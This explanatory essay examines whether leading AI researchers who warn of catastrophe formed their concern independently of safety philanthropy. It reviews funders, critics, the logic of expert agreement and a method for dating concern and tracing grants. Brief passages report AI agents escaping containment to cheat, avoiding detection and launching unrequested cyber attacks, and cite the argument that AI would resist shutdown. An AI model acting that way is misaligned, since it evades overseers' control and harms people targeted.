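# Grants to established AI researchers who warn of catastrophe, and what they show about independence

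## The funders, the researchers and the dispute over independence

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Several of the most senior researchers in the field think that chance is high enough to call for urgent action. Some of them, or the centres they run, have received money from safety philanthropy, which is private giving whose stated aim is to reduce that risk. Critics suspect that this funding influences the warnings, while the researchers say they formed their concerns independently of it.

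### The researchers, and why their word counts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Since 2016 he has led the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the dispute. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, is the most-cited AI researcher in the world according to LawZero (2025), the nonprofit he launched that June to build AI that is safe by design. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton, who has since also won a Nobel Prize, said in May 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Until then he had earned his living at Google, not from grants of the kind in dispute.

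That same month, Hinton and Bengio both signed the best-known warning, a one-sentence 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, signed too.

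The organisers used famous names to attract signatories. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business outlet The Logic, describes an email from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic), and Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about the worst risks. Two months earlier, Brena had signed the institute's open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems, because he was concerned about job losses and the misuse of personal data. He did not sign the extinction sentence because he thought it had little science behind it.

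Ministers listened too. After attending the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, said that "everyone acknowledged" a potential existential risk. He cited Bengio's appointment to chair an international study of advanced AI as proof of Canada's leadership. Most ministers and voters can't check the technical case themselves, so they rely on the reputations of the people who make it. It therefore matters whether a donor influenced what those people believe.

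### Effective altruism and the funders

Much of the dispute concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, as Forlini recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Early causes included malaria and the treatment of farm animals. Some members then took up longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. On that view, a technology that might end humanity should be addressed first. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area, and 80,000 Hours, a leading organisation in the movement, declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem.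 Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that these decisions only looked like a major shift in focus.

The effective altruism label became a liability after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. A researcher linked to the movement is now partly associated with that scandal.

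Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the funder closest to the movement. Most of its money comes from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has publicly identified with effective altruism, and his wife Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki puts its grants since 2014 at over $4 billion, including those for global health and other causes besides AI. Coefficient Giving thinks the AI share is too small. It argues that AI safety gets much less money than other large risks, and compares it with the $9 billion to $15 billion that philanthropists spent on the climate in 2023. That comparison does not fully answer the critics, because a sum that is small next to climate giving can still be very large next to what academics who study AI risk could raise elsewhere.

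The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is harder to classify. The nonprofit gave grants to AI researchers in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money, and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has also given it large sums. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told Brownell in 2023 that FLI is not affiliated with effective altruism and had taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. The Washington Examiner nonetheless describes FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, which is consistent with Aguirre's account only if "funded" includes grants that had ended. FLI shares a cause and a past donor with the effective altruism movement, but that does not make it a member.

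Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, a changing group of assessors recommends grants, and donors pay them. Its first money, about $2 million in 2019, came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that had received it from Tallinn, so his name did not appear at the last step. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main round for 2026, more than twice the top of its estimate. It lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources for dozens of entries, so counting the two men as separate backers of the field would miss some overlap.

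The recipients vary widely. PauseAI Global, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, gets about $1.5 million from the two donors together. Of the two, only Tallinn gives to the Center for AI Safety and to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets $807,000. He is also listed as giving $646,000 to a centre that houses effective altruists while they study, and $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The fund therefore supports the movement but also gives outside it. It also has a link to Russell, because Andrew Critch, who set up the fund with Tallinn's support, holds a part-time post at Russell's centre.

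Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It entered the dispute in June 2025 as one of the backers that together gave LawZero about $30 million, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Its tie to effective altruism is the weakest in the group. The Decoder lists it among LawZero's donors and says that "many" of them belong to the movement, without saying which.

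### From "coordinated" to "hoax"

Brownell made the most careful version of the charge. She called the open letters part of "a coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade lawmakers and the public that AI threatens humanity's existence. She reported that Open Philanthropy had given money to both FLI and the Center for AI Safety, was paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate, and had made at least six grants to researchers at Canadian institutions. She also reported that most of the organisations behind the British summit had links to effective altruism. Richard Sutton, a Canadian AI pioneer of the same generation as Hinton and Bengio, told her that Bengio had asked him to sign the pause letter. Sutton refused, and he described the statements as "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way" to change what people consider acceptable to say.

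Bengio replied by email that he was not affiliated with FLI or the Center for AI Safety and did not identify as an effective altruist, and he defended the letters as essential to protecting democracy and society. He did not directly answer Brownell's question about what effect the ideas of effective altruists and like-minded thinkers had on him. The question was fair, since Bengio had written on his blog that a book by Russell was a turning point in his awareness of the risk, and Open Philanthropy funds Russell's centre. Brownell wrote that it was unclear whether Bengio and Hinton shared the movement's worldview or only its concern about AI.

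Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University and one of the people she cited, made the narrower charge that the abundance of money had probably swayed "the more junior faculty members" who were moving into the field. Young academics need grants to build a career. His explanation is plausible, but it applies least to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who already had established careers and whose names gave the letters credibility.

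Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that she counts hundreds of organisations and more than $1 billion from a handful of donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. She concludes that the "inflated ecosystem" is top-down rather than grassroots. If she is right, the same warning from forty institutes comes from far fewer than forty independent sources. Her map is weaker evidence about any one scientist's independence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that the groups on the map share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate.

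Surveys of ordinary researchers have drawn the same suspicion. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, made public in January 2024, half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 percent or more. AI Impacts, the group that ran it, had received money from Open Philanthropy, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects the objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main learned society, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a doomer's perspective. That objection is to the wording, so it would apply whoever had paid for the survey. Katja Grace, who led the research, said she had written one of the better pieces on why AI might not drive humanity extinct.

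By 2025 the charge had reached Bengio's own laboratory, LawZero. In *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users*, a Financial Times article on the laboratory's launch, Criddle (2025) remarked that many of Bengio's funders subscribe to effective altruism. This remark about the donors is compatible with everything Bengio had told The Logic about himself.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took the argument much further. Citing Weiss-Blatt's work, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, he offered polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polling doesn't show that donations caused this gap, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Adelstein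 told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what these donors talk about. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

In September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for slower development, Trump said of the danger that "the whole thing is a hoax", and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) describes the campaign in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. It does not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

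Critics outside the administration have made their own complaints. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) criticizes the movement from the left as a justification for the wealth of Silicon Valley's elite. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) objects that a United Nations panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. Trump's officials think the donors want AI stopped, while Ahmed worries that they have a stake in it. Open Philanthropy's history offers some support for both views, since it has paid for research on AI's dangers and also gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

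The most detailed recent attempt to trace the funding is a student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). It examines a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI labs asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter. Wang links one of them, Guidelight AI Standards, to the effective altruism movement through a leader who has had an account on the movement's web forum since 2015 and who was a director at a philanthropy that took $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Wang links the other, Encode AI, to the movement through its donors. These links are real and show that people from the movement helped to run the letter, but they are little evidence of why 1,300 people on AI company salaries chose to sign it.

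### What the replies leave open

Bengio's case in 2026 rests on events that readers can examine without trusting him. In a September post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he pointed to incidents from the previous few months in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. He has also not simply become more pessimistic while donors have funded his work. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he now saw a technical solution. A sceptic will notice that his donors are paying him to develop that solution.

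Adelstein replies more generally that some rich people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". The logic is correct, since a claim about AI is true or false whoever pays the person making it. The incidents Bengio lists are relevant to whether worry is justified now, but they can't show how he came to be worried in 2023, or how Russell did years earlier. That history matters because a minister who cites Bengio is treating his judgement as evidence, and that evidence is weaker if a grant, or the hope of one, helped to form it. The question is whether these researchers came to their concern independently of the money, and what in the public record would show it.

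## What "independent" can mean

People who call Bengio's or Russell's concern independent may mean that no donor paid for it, that nobody in the safety field persuaded him of it, or that he would keep warning if the money stopped. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a researcher while another is false.

### Three claims

The origin claim is that money from safety philanthropy, whether received or expected, did not lead a researcher to the concern. The easiest way to establish it is to show that the researcher was already worried on a known date, before any such money had arrived or was expected. The claim is false if, for example, the researcher took up the subject because a donor had announced grants for it, and only then began to worry. Grant records give the date of the first payment, but they don't show whether a researcher had hoped for money earlier or applied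 without success. An early payment doesn't refute the claim by itself. A researcher might take a safety grant, stay calm for six years, and change her mind when she sees a new system at work. The order of events can't prove the origin claim in her case, so it needs other evidence.

The idea claim is that nobody already in the safety field persuaded the researcher. It is true of someone who worked out the argument alone, or who became alarmed by watching their own systems. The evidence against it usually comes from the researcher, in an interview or a preface that credits a book or a colleague. Bengio's blog post crediting Russell's book counts at least partly against the idea claim in his case, but doesn't affect the origin claim. Grant records provide little evidence about the idea claim because they don't record conversations, and at most they show who funded the person who persuaded the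 researcher.

The persistence claim is that the researcher would still hold and voice the concern if the money stopped. The best evidence is what the researcher does after a grant ends, so the useful entry in a grant record is the end date. The claim has passed a real test if the researcher keeps publishing warnings, but it looks doubtful if they fall quiet and no new evidence about AI explains it. While funding continues, this test is not possible, and the nearest substitute is an occasion when the researcher lost something by speaking out. A researcher may also still hold the concern but stop campaigning about it.

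Imagine a computer scientist called Vera. In 2018 she thinks talk of AI catastrophe is silly. In 2019 a colleague paid by a safety philanthropy explains the argument to her over several lunches, and by December she has published an article warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. She has never received or asked for money from such a donor. The origin claim is true of her, but the idea claim is false. In 2021 the same philanthropy gives her laboratory a grant. When the grant ends in 2025, she still believes what she wrote but stops giving talks about it, so the persistence claim fails on voicing.

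Money the donor gave to Vera's colleague helped persuade her. A critic who finds Vera's own grant in the donor's database may wrongly conclude that it caused her worry. A defender may correctly answer that her article came before the grant, but wrongly conclude that she reached her view entirely on her own.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Vera's history doesn't settle whether advanced AI could kill everyone. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, gives an extreme example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021). German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. The tobacco industry brought up the Nazi precedent when Western countries considered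 smoking bans decades later, but the scientists' finding was still correct.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random replies, will be right about half the time. A belief's origin is evidence that it is false only if the process behind it produces false beliefs more often than true ones, and such processes are rare. A critic who argues from "donors paid for this" to "AI is not dangerous" would therefore have to show that the donors' money steers people towards false beliefs rather than true ones. That requires separate knowledge of how dangerous AI is, which is the point in dispute.

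The same reasoning applies when the origin of a view reflects well on the person who holds it. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control that costs her donations. Voters may admire her courage, but it doesn't make the position correct. Similarly, Hinton's departure from Google is some evidence that he means what he says, but very little evidence about AI.

Boudry nonetheless thinks the textbooks overstate the fallacy. In his view, a belief's origins are irrelevant only when there is conclusive separate evidence for it. Someone who has a proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore having first come to believe it while drunk. Most beliefs have no such proof. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking his word for it and fall back on whatever else you know, although the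 CIA may still be listening.

Klement identifies the kind of argument that opponents can fairly answer by questioning where a belief came from. Suppose a minister argues that the danger is real because leading scientists believe in it, and the best explanation of their belief is that they studied the matter and saw the danger. This argument depends on the origin of the belief, so an opponent may fairly offer another explanation, such as pressure to conform or the hope of a grant. If that explanation is better, the minister's argument fails, though the danger may still be real.

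How much the origins of a researcher's view matter therefore depends on whether the researcher is offering testimony or argument. *Genetic Fallacy*, on the website Fallacy Files, explains that facts about the speaker are relevant only to testimony. A proof can be valid even if it comes from a liar whose word is worth little. Bengio's September 2026 post about misbehaving AI agents is mostly argument. The 2023 extinction statement gave no reasons, so a signature on it is testimony, and it is fair to ask about the signatories' money and influences.

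### Counting experts who agree

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice, someone who can't judge the technical case, can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policymakers, recommends very similar questions.

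Goldman thinks past records may be the best of the five, because a novice can often check a prediction once the date has come, as anyone can with an eclipse. A researcher who warns of human extinction may build a record on smaller predictions about AI, but nobody will be able to use the extinction prediction itself to decide whom to trust. Listeners then have to rely on numbers and reputations, and the pause letter and the extinction statement supplied both.

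Numbers can mislead, and Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, since they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman shows that the point doesn't depend on total obedience. Let H be some hypothesis, X an expert who believes it and Y a second expert who agrees. Y's agreement strengthens the case for H only if

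P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y repeats X's view 80 percent of the time in either case, Y's agreement adds no evidence for anyone who already knows X's view. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Y can avoid being one in two ways. Y can reach the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y can hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. The second way matters a good deal for the idea claim. Vera got the argument from her colleague, so the idea claim is false of her, but if she spent those lunches trying to find flaws in the argument, her agreement is still evidence. A listener needs to know whether she would have caught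 a mistake.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, draws the same distinction between direct influence, where an expert takes another's word for a conclusion, and indirect influence, where the expert weighs the other's evidence and decides. Only direct influence reduces what he calls autonomy. His examples include a doctor who sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis when giving a second opinion, even if she privately gives it some weight. Dellsén also offers a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is a better guide to truth. The proof assumes that autonomous and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Assuming instead that they are equally likely to agree when it is false reverses the result. *Value of independence between experts* bases the case instead on critical triangulation, the idea that a group that examines a hypothesis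 from more points of view is less likely to accept it by mistake. Ten researchers who would look for different flaws therefore add more than ten with the same training, even if all of them think for themselves.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further against Goldman, arguing that even a dependent opinion can add support if its holder was careful about whom to rely on. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* answers her with a story about a logic exam. Beth works out her answer and Chad copies it. If Chad copies blindly, his answer adds nothing. If he checks Beth's work and sometimes corrects it, their agreement means more, because he might have disagreed. Barnett's test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Beth gets five out of six true-or-false questions right. A copied answer then has an 83 percent chance of being correct. If Chad catches half of her mistakes and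 never spoils a right answer, the chance rises to 91 percent when he agrees with her. If he is as good as Beth and works alone, it is about 96 percent when they agree, so checking gets him more than half of the way from copying to full independence.

Under Barnett's test, people with no contact or financial ties can still be dependent if they reason the same way. He imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90 percent of the time and is never misapplied. They may never have met, but their unanimous verdict is exactly as reliable as one person's. AI researchers who have never taken a grant could be similarly dependent if they all rely on one argument, for instance that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off. If the argument has a flaw that none of them would notice, their number does not protect against the error.

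The signatures on the 2023 statements fall somewhere between copying and independent work. Sutton and Brena refused, so agreement among invited scientists was not automatic, which makes the signatures of those who agreed more informative. But a published list leaves out everyone who declined, so readers can't tell from it whether half of those invited signed or one in twenty.

### Conflict of interest and proof of bias

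The grants bear on the fourth kind of evidence on Goldman's list, interests and biases. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as sound research. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect, and it implies nothing about the person's honesty.

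By this definition, Russell and Bengio have a conflict of interest on the size of the risk, because the organisations they lead depend partly on donors who want to reduce it. A scientist at an AI company who calls the risk small has one too. Anyone whose reputation rests on an old prediction has a weaker one, since the National Academies count recognition and career advancement as secondary interests. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than other interests, not because it necessarily corrupts more.

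Research on gifts suggests that even small ones can influence people without their noticing. Researchers accused of a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them, and they may be sincere but mistaken. Outsiders are no better placed to tell, because they can seldom work out a motive from the many small judgements in a piece of work. A disclosed grant is therefore a reason to look harder at what someone says, but it doesn't show that they said anything false or that they would have said something else without it.

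Proving bias takes more evidence. For one person, it might be a letter in which a donor asks for a particular conclusion, or a private estimate of the risk far below the public one. For a group, it takes a comparison, and Goldman cites a 1999 study that compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that wide is good evidence that sponsorship and conclusions are correlated. It doesn't identify which company-funded study went wrong, and companies may have chosen to pay for trials they expected to succeed.

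Goldman worries more about bias across a whole field. If researchers compete for funds by overstating their evidence, the colleagues a novice would ask for a second opinion do the same. Cho's remark about junior faculty expresses a suspicion of this kind. A search for grants in Russell's or Bengio's name would neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Restating a loose claim

"Her concern was independent" is too vague to check. Five steps turn it into a claim that evidence could refute:

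1. Name the concern. Worry about biased software or lost jobs is not worry about extinction, and "this deserves research" is weaker than "this is urgent".
2. Say what the concern is supposed to be independent of: money (the origin claim), the safety field's persuasion (the idea claim) or continued funding (the persistence claim).
3. List the donors that count, and decide whether money for a laboratory, an employer or a co-author counts as well.
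4. Attach a date, or for the persistence claim a period after the funding ended.
5. Write down what finding would show the claim to be false, before looking for it.

For Vera, the result might read: "By December 2019 she had warned in print that advanced AI could kill everyone, and neither she nor her laboratory had received, applied for or discussed money from any safety philanthropy." A grant application from 2018 would refute that sentence, but her colleague's salary would not.

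## How to date a researcher's concern and trace the money

Checking a sentence like the one about Vera requires two timelines, one of the researcher's statements and one of their funding. Both records are messy, and someone who picks dates freely can often put the concern and the first grant in whichever order suits them. The investigator therefore has to set the rules for picking dates before starting the search.

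### Fix the threshold first

"Worried about AI" can mean that a researcher thinks the risk is worth studying, that it is serious enough to need action, or that it could end in human extinction. Some researchers move from the first view to the last over several years, so the date of their concern depends on which view counts as concern.

Whether Bengio's concern came before the money depends on what counts as concern. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017), which describes a grant to his institute (now Mila), he had presented several ideas for safety research before the award, so he evidently thought the topic worth study by then. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. A defender who counts thinking the topic worth study as concern can accurately say that it came before the money, and a critic who counts only the belief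 that AI could kill everyone can accurately say that it came about six years after.

An early statement should count as concern only if it describes a danger as serious as the one that made people ask about the money. If a minister cites a researcher's signature on the extinction statement, the early statement should be about extinction, and an old lecture on reliable software doesn't count. It helps to write an example that would count and one that wouldn't before searching any archive. For instance, "Machines smarter than us could escape our control and kill us" would count, but "AI systems should do what their designers intend" would not, because an engineer could say the same about a lift.

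The timeline should also include how soon the researcher expects the danger. Someone who accepted in 2014 that superhuman machines would be dangerous, but thought they were a century away, may have become alarmed only in 2023, when she cut that estimate to ten years.

Dismissals also help date a concern. Vera thought the idea silly in 2018 and warned of it in print in December 2019, so her concern began between those dates. If a grant falls inside such an interval, the dates don't establish whether the grant or the concern came first, and the entry should be marked "order unknown".

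### Ranking the evidence for a date

A dated publication or recorded talk is the best evidence because the researcher can't rewrite it once a dispute about money begins. It shows that she held the view by that date, though she may have held it for years. Journals can take a year to print a paper, so the submission date is a better guide than the issue date. Web pages and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) can change after posting, so the version to cite is the one from the time, which a web archive often has.

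A signed letter has an equally firm date, but the signer usually didn't write it. Brena signed the 2023 pause letter because of concerns about jobs and personal data, so it would be a mistake to count his signature as fear of extinction. That mistake is less likely with the extinction statement, which contains only one claim. Even then, the date of a signature shows when someone responded to an organiser's request, which may be long after they began to worry.

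The researcher's own later account ranks third. It is often the only evidence of what she thought before she published and of what changed her mind. But people can misremember their past opinions, and someone known for a warning has reasons to shift the date, either earlier to suggest foresight or later to suggest that she held out until the evidence was strong. Her account deserves more weight if she gave it before anyone asked about funding, if it includes details that others can check, or if it counts against her, as Bengio's credit to Russell's book counts against the idea claim.

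Other people's recollections rank last, because a colleague may remember a conversation correctly but get the year wrong. A note written at the time is better, even if a third party wrote it, but the writer's purpose still matters. When Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 of "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own, it was explaining why it had chosen him. The phrase doesn't show how serious he thought the risk was.

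When two kinds of evidence conflict, the higher-ranked one sets the date and the other goes in a note.

### Where grants leave records

Funders' own databases are the natural place to start because they list the recipient, the amount and usually a purpose, but none is complete. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that the funder publishes "the vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months, and that some entries group similar grants together. In mid-2025, the funder stopped producing summary pages for most grants.

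An older policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, gives more detail about the gaps. The funder left out some grants because a hostile government might target the grantee, political opponents might use the information, or the grantee had asked for privacy. In 2023 it also stopped naming people on most pages about grants to individuals and removed names from some older pages. A search today can therefore miss a page that named the researcher in 2022. This affects independent researchers more than professors, whose grants usually go to a university.

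The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes one table that goes back to 2019. It lists the funding round rather than the award date, along with the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives it and the purpose. The entries are recommendations, and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* cautions that some may never become grants and that details can change. The announcement recommended $101,000 for a language-technology group at the University of Toronto, but the later table splits the money between Toronto and the University of Michigan.

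Since 2025, many awards have included a matching pledge, which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, is listed with $1,607,000 for 2025, all of it marked as a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement lists a pledge of $1,392,000, and the $215,000 difference equals an advance the fund had already awarded. Recording the full sum as money received may therefore overstate what the institute got.

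American tax filings provide a check on what funders choose to publish. A private foundation such as Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna set up, must list the grants it pays on Form 990-PF. Other American charities file Form 990, which names the US organisations they gave more than $5,000, but the public version withholds the names of their own donors. For grants abroad, Form 990 gives the region and purpose but not the recipient's name, so a payment to Montreal would appear only as money sent to North America. The University of California doesn't file Form 990 because it is a state body. These filings come out months after the year they cover and are little help in finding the date a donor agreed to a grant.

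Canadian charities file an annual return called the T3010. The public part lists the other charities an organisation gave money to and the total it received from abroad. Charities report the names of large foreign donors to the tax authority in a confidential schedule. A reader can therefore learn from the return that a charity had foreign income, but not that it came from a particular donor in California.

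Some recipients announce their grants. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy on 29 August 2016. Such a notice shows that the recipient knew where the money came from, which a tax form can't. Pooled funds make the donor harder to identify. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies. A researcher with a grant from it has taken money from both safety philanthropy and the AI industry.

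Papers often end with a funding note, which can reveal support for a co-author or a student. A missing note is only weak evidence that there was no grant, because Coefficient Giving tells grantees in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* to follow their field's disclosure norms, and says that if they would rather leave the funder out, "that's fine too".

Websites that combine several funders' data save time but introduce their own errors. A user commented on the forum page for the *EA Grants Database* that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the funder's own site had newer ones. The nonprofit Candid compiles grant data from many American funders, but its *Grants Data Fact Sheet* says Candid has a grant's title only if the funder supplied it directly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* bases its figures for Coefficient Giving on public grants alone. These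 sites are good for finding leads, which then need checking against the funder's own page.

### The ledger

The findings go into a ledger with one row per award. Four real entries show how to fill it in.

| Funder | Legal recipient | Named researcher | Amount | Award date | Purpose | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | University of California, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | $5,555,550 over five years | August 2016 | Launch of CHAI | Through the university to the centre |
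| Open Philanthropy | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup | $2,400,000 over four years | May or July 2017 | Technical research on risks from advanced AI | Also listed by Good Ventures |
| Jaan Tallinn | Cambridge in America | David Krueger | $1,000,000 | First round of 2021 | General support of his research group | Fund's recommendation, then a charity linked to the University of Cambridge |
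| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | Apollo Research PBC | None | $9,000 and $306,000 | 2026 round | Work on AI scheming and governance | Fund's recommendation |

The top row is easy to trace because Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* names the researcher and the legal recipient and gives the month. The third row is harder. Someone searching for grants to the University of Cambridge could miss Krueger's because the charity that received it has a different name. Another entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund table, for $365,000 in 2024, lists the regents of the University of California as the organisation. Only the purpose column shows that the money supports one professor, Emma Pierson.

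The researcher column should stay blank unless a record names someone. Tallinn's $4 million grant to Mila in 2024 was for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, and the table names no researcher. Bengio founded Mila, but entering his name for that reason would record a guess as a fact. Open Philanthropy's *Mila AI Safety Research* lists a $50,000 grant to Mila among related items. The same guess would have been wrong there, because that grant paid for a workshop led by another professor, Jacob Steinhardt.

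Each grant's purpose needs its own column because a funder's category can be wider than the dispute. Open Philanthropy filed a grant of CAN$295,900 to Mila under potential risks from advanced AI, but the project was about whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. Longterm Wiki's *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists a companion grant of CAN$266,200 to the university for joint work with Mila on the same subject. Searching only for grants to Mila would therefore miss about half of the money. The currency also matters, since the Mila grant is US$237,931.

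The route column lists every organisation between the donor and the researcher and is usually the hardest to complete. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that the company employing most of its staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to an affiliate or to outside partners, such as the Good Ventures Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts a donor-advised fund. Stanford's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* describes such a fund as a charitable investment account. The donor puts money in, takes a tax deduction and recommends grants, and the host has the authority to approve them. The host legally makes the gift, so its name is the one on the tax form.

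Many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rows for 2019 and 2020 list the source only as "SFF DAF", without naming a person. Other donors choose to stay anonymous, and DonorsTrust's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells clients that a grant can reach a charity as a gift from an adviser who wishes to remain anonymous. If the researcher doesn't know who paid either, she can hardly be trying to please that donor, although the money may still keep her laboratory open.

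When a grant passes through another organisation, the funder's records may not name the researchers who receive the money. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI, worth $1,912,000 in total. The largest, $1,186,000 for "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction", helped pay for FLI's own grants to researchers, but the list doesn't name those researchers. Funders can also support a researcher by paying for staff. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes a $403,890 grant to an outside nonprofit to hire people who would assist Russell's centre.

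### Conflicting dates and double counting

Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* dates the 2017 grant to May. Open Philanthropy's page gives July, the month it was published. Neither page explains the difference. If a researcher had first spoken out in June 2017, the money would have come first only according to the May date.

A single grant has separate dates for approval, signature, payment and publication, so a gap of two months between two of them is not suspicious. According to Coefficient Giving, the median time from approval to payment for universities outside the United States was 76 days in 2024. The ledger should show both dates and use the earlier one to test the origin claim, because that test is harder for the researcher to pass.

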